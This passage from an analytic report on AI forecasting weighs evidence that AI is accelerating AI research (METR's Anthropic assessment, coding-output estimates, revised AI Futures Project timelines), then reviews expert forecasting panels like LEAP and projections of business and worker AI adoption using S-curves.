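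Code output offers a check that does not depend on opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, the eightfold increase raises research output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if code and other work are closer substitutes or closer complements, because researchers would have shifted their time accordingly.

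The estimate changes if the new code is worth less. AI may write more lines for the same function, and people write extra tools because it has become easy. Allowing for longer code and for AI helping least with the most important code brings the estimate to about 2. Kwa's central guess was 2.5. Kwa's figure supports Kokotajlo's starting value better than the trial or the survey does, though it covers research as a whole and Kokotajlo's covers only coding.

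### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these figures measures how fast AI itself improves. METR tried to measure that directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It did not test Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

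The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so unreleased models count too. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

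When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Slow growth before late 2025 could also make the later growth look unusual.

After weighing all its evidence, most of the METR team estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. They confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

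Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said such information could speed up other developers. METR could describe where the redactions mattered and kept control of its conclusions. The private version of Anthropic's August risk report gives some support, since its central estimate was just below 2, and Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Anthropic also had a commercial and regulatory interest in the answer, but it is hard to say in which direction, because a large speed-up impresses investors while a factor of 2 triggers the company's own safety rules.

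The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI follows from METR's estimate. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, its part is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. On an additive scale, adding 80% of the extra pace to the old pace gives 1.8, or 1.72 starting from the AECI figure of 1.9. Applying the multiplicative method to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.4, without allowing for uncertainty about the 80%. The figure of 1.4 for all developers would give 1.3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies this question, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so 1.3 would be at the top of his range.

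### Why faster progress requires much faster staff

A 1.7-fold speed-up of progress is far more than a 1.7-fold increase in what employees get done. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI capability depends on both software and training compute. If each contributes half of the usual growth and AI speeds up only the software half, software has to progress three times as fast to double total growth, because 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

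Software progress in turn depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If they matter equally and experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of the required software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra also allows for diminishing returns. Several months of faster progress use up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour, and the labour speedup might have to be about 10 times.

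Informal polls at Anthropic came close to Cotra's figure, though the match may be a coincidence. In October, staff voting with emoji in Slack put their average speed-up from the best internal model at a factor of about 12. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If the split between software and compute stays equal, but the speed-up is 1.7 and the exponent for labour is 0.55, the required uplift is a factor of about 5 before accounting for diminishing returns.

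Kwa's 2.5 for the spring is lower than all of these, though uplift probably grew over the summer. With the same exponent, an uplift of 2.8 makes software research 1.77 times as fast and total progress only about 1.4 times as fast. One explanation is that AI had begun to help with much more than code, and another is that METR's estimate is too high.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

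The group's forecasts for AC moved earlier twice in 2026. In November it forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) instead.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC late 2029 | AC early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | AC mid-2028 | AC mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | AC November 2027 | AC January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added |
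| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's assessment |

The AC dates are medians. Lifland's December date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), while another of the group's posts puts it in mid-2032. In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AC required from three years to one.

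Brendan Halstead's median for AC was January 2029. The forecasters disagree more than their August medians suggest. Kokotajlo gave AC a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. Lifland takes seriously the possibility that progress stalls before AC, and refining the estimate of a five-month doubling time would not rule that out.

Before METR's report, Kokotajlo put a 50% chance on SAR arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues admit that even his version of the model, the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. They then tried several methods of forecasting SAR. Extrapolating AI's research taste, its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. A chart of the share of Anthropic's research that AI had automated gave late 2027, and self-reported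 uplift gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates became later because fewer runs had such steep growth.

These results are less independent than the number of methods suggests, because most of the methods rely on figures from Anthropic. A forecaster who trusted the old model would also start with a 4% probability, or odds of 24 to 1 against, that the speed-up is 1.7 or more. They would reach even odds only if METR's findings were 24 times as likely with a speed-up that large as with a smaller one. An estimate that could plausibly have been 1.3, with most of its support redacted, doesn't seem to be such strong evidence on its own.

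Lifland and colleagues can reply that the old model was probably wrong, and they list possible errors in its parameters and structure without settling on one. That is reasonable, but an unexplained failure is a reason for wider ranges as well as earlier dates. A projection written in December 2026 should treat SAR in 2027 as a serious possibility and still put substantial probability on the 2030s.

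### Compute, judgment and slow experiments

The main argument against continued acceleration is that as coding gets faster, other parts of research become the bottleneck. Coding has sped up quickly at OpenAI, according to data it published in September 2026. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown a lot, so these figures don't show how many of the extra experiments came from agents.

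OpenAI's data also suggest that compute is scarce. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the compute allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models quickly enough to use about 85% of the freed compute. If compute had been plentiful, less work would have been waiting for it.

But compute keeps growing, and better AI helps to pay for it. Kwa puts the growth at threefold a year, which by itself would multiply research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. This argument is weaker if the loop is so slow that money or power limits compute before AI reaches SAR.

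People inside the companies mention judgment more than any other bottleneck. High-level planning accounts for a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. If this comparison holds, counting the improvements agents find would exaggerate how far they could get without people.

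OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. That system would need the judgment that people still provide when they direct the intern. If AI acquires that judgment on schedule, the need for human judgment will no longer be a bottleneck. Companies' goals are weak evidence that this will happen, even though OpenAI met its intern goal by its own measurements.

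Slow experiments are a different kind of limit on progress, since a training run may still take weeks even if an agent writes the code for it in an afternoon. But slow coding was also part of the delay. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Kwa also shows that other work can't have been a strict limit, unless the extra code was of little value. If coding took half of researchers' time and they needed code and everything else in fixed proportions, the amount of code could at most have doubled, but it grew eightfold.

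AI might also speed up progress only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary parts that each use compute, where AI can make only one of them more efficient. If both parts start out using the same amount of compute, reducing one part's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Some improvements also have a limit, since code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Such gains would look like an acceleration for a year or two, and the AECI data cover only one year since the change.

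According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which makes the best-informed response especially hard to check. In a July note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham concluded that the evidence for each proposed bottleneck was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Since neither side bears the burden of proof, a forecaster needs to assign probabilities both to such an acceleration and to bottlenecks preventing it.

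Companies could also choose to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown at about the time the company published its September data (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might stay narrow, because the feedback loop only requires AI that is good at improving algorithms, and a computer can often score those improvements. Cunningham and colleagues show that such progress could accelerate without a similar acceleration in AI's broader usefulness, for instance because good data on other kinds of work remained scarce. A staged projection should therefore use SAR to mark the start of a stage in AI research, and set separate entry conditions for the stages for work and decisions.

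## Using expert surveys and forecasting panels

Trend models can only extend measured quantities, such as compute or task length. They can't give the chance that governments will restrict AI development by 2035, or that hospitals will leave a capable system unused. A forecaster can put these questions to a panel and get probabilities, the panelists' reasons, and a measure of their disagreement. Panels can also estimate the effects of capabilities that don't exist yet. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, under several hypothetical conditions.

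Panelists read about the same trends as everyone else, though, so their agreement with a trend model adds little independent support.

### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey its members about once a month for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the institute invited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, mostly based on citations, conference papers, work on large models or jobs at think tanks. The first three surveys included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and typically spent 44 minutes on a survey, while superforecasters earn half as much and took twice as long.

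Only about 7% of the experts on the institute's recruitment lists completed a survey. Staff of top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, which the institute defined broadly enough to include anyone working on AI safety, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. When the institute reweights the answers to correct for these imbalances, the main results barely change. But weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as a greater willingness to answer among people who find AI progress exciting.

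The institute settles questions with published data or commissioned research where it can. If there are no data, it plans to ask panelists on the closing date for their best estimate of the true value. For some later questions, it may instead reward panelists based on how their answers compare with those of others on the panel.

The panel scores probabilities with the Brier score. For quantities, panelists usually give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The scoring rule penalizes a 25th percentile that is above the actual value three times as much as one that is equally far below it, and the reverse holds for the 75th. Under these rules, panelists get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

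### The spring 2026 forecasts

The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The experts gave an 80% chance that a panel majority will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, their median date was 2050, and they gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039. The unconditional chance by 2039 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%. Linear interpolation between the published dates gives about 22% by the end of 2040.

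Multiplying the two probabilities would be exact for one person's answers, but LEAP's figures are medians of many people's answers. For example, one expert might be certain that AGI will arrive before 2100 and give it a 50% chance of arriving by 2039. A second might give AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 0% chance of arriving by 2039. The midpoints of their answers are 80% and 25%, which match LEAP's medians and multiply to 20%. But the experts' unconditional chances of AGI by 2039 are 50% and 0%, which average 25%. People who are surer of AGI probably also expect it sooner, so 20% may be somewhat low.

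The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that it would be comparable to agriculture and 11% that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Together these make 35%, well above the roughly 22% for AGI. Apparently many experts think AI could transform society without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI, or before the panel agrees that it has. A staged projection therefore shouldn't assume that every large social change has to come after AGI.

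The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier, so it could compare the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The impact that superforecasters expected rose by 0.39 on a ten-level scale, about twice as much as the impact that experts expected. LEAP's main advantage over one-off surveys is that it asks the same people the same questions again. A change between one-off surveys may only mean that different people answered.

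### Why other forecasts are so much earlier

Leaders of AI companies have given much earlier dates for AGI. Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of what he calls minimal AGI by 2028. In January 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's current term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said something people could reasonably call AGI was five to ten years away, possibly closer to five. The AI Futures Project expects what it calls a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) during 2027.

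Differences in definition explain part of the gap. Legg's definition requires only what most people can do, and SAR covers only AI research. But Hassabis meant all the cognitive capabilities humans have, which is at least as broad as LEAP's definition. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI is similarly broad, and the project's forecasters still gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. LEAP's extra conditions on release, cost and recognition by the panel could add some years, but they seem unlikely to add twenty.

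LEAP's question about task length shows how much forecasters disagree even when they all use the same definition. LEAP asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The longest measured 80% time horizon on 8 May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes, which is 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. AI would reach eight hours in February 2027 if the doubling time were 7 months, or in November 2026 if it were 4.3 months. The experts must have expected the trend to slow down a lot, or given it little weight.

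They also answered before AI's major results in mathematics that autumn and before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Company leaders also see unreleased models, but they have a commercial interest in optimistic forecasts.

Selection is harder to measure. Computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers on the panel gave similar forecasts, so a different mix of professions would probably not change LEAP's median much. Superforecasters, whom the institute chose for accuracy on other subjects, had a median of 2047. But only 20 of the 339 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. And people who start AGI companies, or who spend their careers writing about a rapid takeoff, probably expected early AGI before they saw any recent evidence. Asking the AI Futures Project's forecasters LEAP's exact question would help separate these causes.

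### How wording changes the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about when machines will outperform people. The median date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The 69-year gap therefore suggests that many respondents don't have a settled date and work one out from whatever the question brings to mind.

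The wording of a question affects estimates of risk as well as dates. In the journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. The difference was far larger in an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey, where the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of other rare events. Answers about very small risks are especially sensitive to the format, so this result is weaker evidence about questions with probabilities near 50%.

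LEAP has also had problems with wording. The institute threw out a question about AI in schools because panelists had interpreted it in opposite ways. The main text of its spring survey summary defines AGI by the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote refers to "top human performance", a harder standard.

The most serious mistake was in how Murphy and colleagues first reported forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the "rapid" scenario, in which AI can surpass the best human minds and workers. The panelists had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match.

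Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects one panelist in five to call it rapid. The expert should answer LEAP's question with 20% for rapid progress, despite thinking it has no chance of happening. An expected share of the vote equals a probability only if panelists will all agree in 2030 on which scenario came true. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the report in December 2025. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

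Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and AI that can do half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. Respondents who expected less progress had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that the wording "best matching" covers such cases. That is a fair defence, but it means nobody can tell how many of the votes for slow progress came from people who expected a standstill.

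The scenarios are also poor entry conditions because their parts can arrive years apart. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds novel solutions to difficult problems. That stopped being true of mathematics in 2026, regardless of how household robots develop.

### LEAP's forecasts against events

On 20 April 2026 the record for the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which matches METR's old estimate of the doubling time. The newer estimate of 4.3 months would have given almost 6 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes.

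The record has probably passed 3.4 hours since then. METR's November estimate of about a work week at 50% success implies an 80% horizon of 10 hours if k, the steepness of the success curve, is 1, and 4 hours if k is 0.6. METR had changed its tasks by November, so the comparison is inexact. The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. At the same seven-month doubling rate, the horizon would grow from 3.4 hours to eight by September 2027, but their median for eight hours was 2030.

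In August and September 2025 the institute asked a harder question, whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these problems in 2000, with a $1 million prize for each, and six were still open. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert put the chance at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts put it at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

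AI solved the first problem within a year of the survey. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents took 88 hours and built on a strategy from two Spanish mathematicians.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the proof was correct and that it proved the right theorem. Several independent checking programs had accepted it. The joint statement doesn't mention AI, but Alpöge wrote that he had found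 the proof "working with Claude" (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

If the yearly chance were constant, a 10% chance of a solution by the end of 2027 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. One surprise of that size doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated, but it is in the same direction as their misses on benchmarks and task length.

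Part of the explanation is that they were also forecasting how soon a solution would be formally recognised. The question resolves "yes" only if the Clay institute credibly reports a solution and most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. Many of the sceptics pointed out that Clay waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and that its only award so far took more than seven years.

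If Clay reports nothing until it awards a prize, the 2027 question will resolve "no" even though AI has already solved two of the problems. A second seven-year wait would make the 2030 question resolve "no" as well. The same 10% forecast would score 0.01 if the 2027 question resolved "no" and 0.81 if it resolved "yes". Anyone using such an event as an entry condition should date the achievement and its official recognition separately.

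Optimistic panelists often cited Hassabis, who had suggested in January 2025 that DeepMind might need only another 12 to 18 months to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes. He was right about the problem and nearly right about the date, but another company solved it. Some pessimists thought the problems needed a new kind of AI, and one quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

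Even developers had trouble seeing how close the results were. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on 10 August 2026, reported that an unreleased Claude model had attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but had improved a known result on a related problem. Alpöge released his proof just over three months later.

### Combining forecasters

It is better to combine forecasts by averaging their probabilities for each year than by averaging their median dates. The table shows this for LEAP's median expert and an invented forecaster who accepts LEAP's definition of AGI but expects it much sooner. LEAP's figures are its conditional probabilities multiplied by 0.8, except the 2030 figure, which is a guess.

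| AGI by | LEAP's median expert | Fast forecaster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |
| 2039 | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| 2050 | 40% | 95% | 67.5% |
| 2065 | 60% | 98% | 79% |

The two medians are about 2057 and 2030, and their average is 2043 or 2044. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a 50% chance of AGI by about 2037. It also gives a chance of more than 25% by 2030, which a single date in the 2040s would leave out. This method still works when someone thinks AGI may never arrive and so may have no median date to average.

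Murphy and colleagues combine LEAP's answers by fitting a curve to each expert's three percentiles and then averaging the curves, using the survey weights. Across all questions of this type, 49% of the total variance came from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and 51% from disagreement between experts. The combined distribution is therefore about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's (1/√0.49).

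LEAP's headline figures don't include this extra width. For example, the median 25th and 75th percentiles for the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030 were 9% and 28%, while those of the combined distribution were 7.3% and 34.6%. The 25% chance of AGI by 2039 is the same kind of headline figure, so a combined distribution would probably reach 25% earlier. Its extremes would be less reliable, because nobody asked the experts for anything beyond their 25th and 75th percentiles.

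Averaging can produce miscalibrated forecasts even from people who are individually well calibrated. Suppose two people start from even odds, see entirely separate evidence, and each conclude that an event is 70% likely. Their combined evidence gives odds of (7/3)², or a probability of about 84%, but averaging gives 70%. AI forecasters mostly share the same evidence, so adjusting their average by this much would overcorrect. Murphy and colleagues note that a simple median also does quite well for a single yes-or-no question.

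Averaging forecasts makes sense only if the forecasters answered the same question. Averaging LEAP's probabilities for AGI with the AI Futures Project's for SAR would produce a number that describes neither milestone. Anyone combining them first has to estimate the delay between the two milestones, such as how long after SAR an affordable system could do every office job, and include the uncertainty about that delay.

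## Projecting how fast AI comes into use

AI's capabilities are growing much faster than people's use of it. METR's time horizon has recently doubled every four to seven months. The share of US work hours in which people use generative AI rose from 4.1% in the second half of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* At that rate, the share takes almost three years to double.

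AI use depends on capability, but also on budgets, managers, regulations and how long old equipment lasts. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed gave, on average, a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Most still forecast near-normal economic growth, partly because they expected slow adoption.

The same forecast of use can be consistent with very different assumptions about capability. LEAP's median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. This could mean that AI can help with 60% of hours and people use it in 30% of those, or that it can help with 20% and people use it in 90% of those. Without better AI, use could grow to at most 60% of hours in the first case and 20% in the second.

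### How long earlier technologies took

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster. *How do new technologies diffuse* (World Intellectual Property Organization) finds that the average lag fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000.

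These lags are the time until a technology first reaches a country. AI has already reached almost everywhere that has the internet, so how much people use it is a better guide to the years ahead. Developing economies still use technologies 53% as intensively as advanced economies, according to the same paper. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that such gaps close by about 4% a year, so they take roughly 17 years to halve. A worldwide projection therefore needs later dates for poorer countries.

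Electricity spread slowly through American factories. Electric motors supplied about 5% of their mechanical power in 1899 and a little over half in 1919, nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station opened. The economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Steam-powered factories ran all their machines from long overhead shafts. Most of the benefit of electricity came only when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole building, which made little sense until the old plant wore out.

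Home computers also spread slowly, since they were expensive and most households had no pressing use for one. The internet spread faster because it used telephone lines and computers that people already had. Smartphones replaced phones that people were going to replace within a few years anyway. Generative AI has the same advantage because it runs on existing devices. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that, counting from each technology's first mass-market product, generative AI had spread as fast as the personal computer at work, and faster than either the PC or the internet overall.

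### Fitting an S-curve

Adoption often starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off. The usual formula for this S-curve is

share(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

where K is the ceiling, t0 is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and k is the speed. To fit it, choose a value for K, calculate ln(share / (K − share)) for each reading, and draw the best straight line through the results. The slope is k, and the line crosses zero at t0. With a ceiling of 100%, going from 10% to 50% takes about 2.2/k years.

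The table applies this to earlier technologies, using David's history, Census Bureau household surveys and Pew Research Center polls. The last row comes from the Census Bureau's survey of US businesses.

| Technology | Change in share | k per year, if K = 100% | Years from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, share of factory power | 5% (1899) to 53% (1919) | 0.15 | 14 |
| Computers, US households | 8% (1984) to 51% (2000) | 0.15 | 14 |
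| Internet, US households | 18% (1997) to 50% (2001) | 0.38 | 6 |
| Smartphones, US adults | 35% (2011) to 77% (2016) | 0.33 | 7 |
| AI, US businesses | 17% (Nov 2025) to 25% (Oct 2026) | 0.50 | 4 |

By this measure AI is spreading faster than the other technologies, but the rows count different things. A business counts as an AI user if it used AI for anything in the past two weeks, while a factory had to buy motors to be counted. The row for computers covers only homes, and offices adopted computers faster.

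Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reprints the survey's results for all US employer businesses. The share using AI was 17.3% in the two weeks ending 16 November 2025, 19.8% in mid-April 2026 and 24.6% in the two weeks ending 4 October. Here are three curves fitted to all 24 readings in that period, each with a different ceiling.

| Ceiling K | k per year | t0 | Typical error to date | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
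|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.81 | April 2026 | 0.5 points | 32% | 39% | 40% |
| 60% | 0.60 | June 2027 | 0.5 points | 35% | 54% | 60% |
| 100% | 0.50 | February 2029 | 0.5 points | 37% | 72% | 97% |

All three fit the data about equally well. They differ by only five points at the end of 2027 but by 57 at the end of 2035. Before adoption starts to level off, the data contain very little information about where it will stop, so a forecaster has to choose the ceiling, K, on other grounds and should show the results for several values.

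A ceiling of 40% looks too low. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that businesses with at least 250 employees already averaged 40.7% over the six surveys to early October. Those with one to four employees were at 23.3%, and they would have to stop adopting AI soon for the overall share to level off at 40%. The last four readings are also above all three curves, so growth shows no sign of slowing yet. But a ceiling of 100% may be too high, because over half of US firms have fewer than five employees and some of them may never need AI.

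Firms' own plans provide a short-range check. TechInformed reports on a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared what firms expected with what they did. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. In 2023, firms had expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%.

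### When the question changes

The Census Bureau has changed its survey question about business AI use twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". The share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. The bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and the share rose to about 18%. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that with the new wording, measured use rose by 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing.

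Joining the old and new data would make adoption look much faster than it was. With a ceiling of 100%, the old and new data each give a growth rate k of about 0.5. A single curve from 3.7% in 2023 to 24.6% in 2026 gives 0.7, and half of businesses would then be using AI by spring 2028 instead of early 2029.

On 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new wording has not caused an obvious break. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses now answer "do not know", up from 10–11% in late 2025. Nobody has shown that the new wording caused the increase, but if some of the newly unsure businesses use AI, the survey now undercounts users by more than before.

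Whom a survey counts matters even more than its wording. In late 2025, 18% of firms used AI, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the share at 32% when firms are weighted by their number of employees. Allen cites a household survey in which 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and a survey of executives in which firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the workforce. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but that figure covers only customers of Ramp, a corporate spending company, who may be unusually keen on software.

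### Access, daily use and reorganised work

The stage in which "most employees use AI at work" has already begun if using it a few times a year counts, but it is a long way off if only daily use counts. Most of the figures in this table come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the last two come from the FRED Blog.

| What people have or do | Share in the US | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Employer has integrated AI | 49% of employees | August 2026 |
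| Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% of employees | August 2026 |
| Use it at least a few times a week | 32% of employees | August 2026 |
| Use it daily | 16% of employees | August 2026 |
| Strongly agree that AI has transformed how their organisation works | 14% of employees where the employer has adopted AI | May 2026 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 6.3% of hours | Second quarter of 2026 |
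| Work hours saved | 2.2% of hours | Second quarter of 2026 |

About half of employees work for an organisation that has adopted AI, and 14% of those employees strongly agree that it has transformed work, which is about 7% of all employees. These answers are opinions, and a forecaster would do better to measure something such as the share of orders or insurance claims that a company handles without a person.

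AI is used in most occupations, but often by a minority of workers. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, while at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 38,375 adults, found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of the hours AI saved. The national average for time saved could therefore rise quickly, even without new users, if more existing users came to use AI the way this 9% do.

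LEAP's forecast that AI will assist 18% of work hours by 2030 is close to the current exponential trend. Assisted hours will reach 19% or 20% at the end of 2030 if they keep growing at the same percentage rate as since 2024, but only about 12% if they grow by the same number of percentage points each year. An S-curve far below its ceiling is nearly exponential, which favours the higher figure. But Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies do not follow a logistic curve once they accounted for intensity of use, so the S-curve is a safer model for the number of users than for hours.

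Companies report smaller effects than individuals do. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. An executive may not notice a gain of 1%, so small effects could be more common than these answers suggest.

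### From faster coding to finished software

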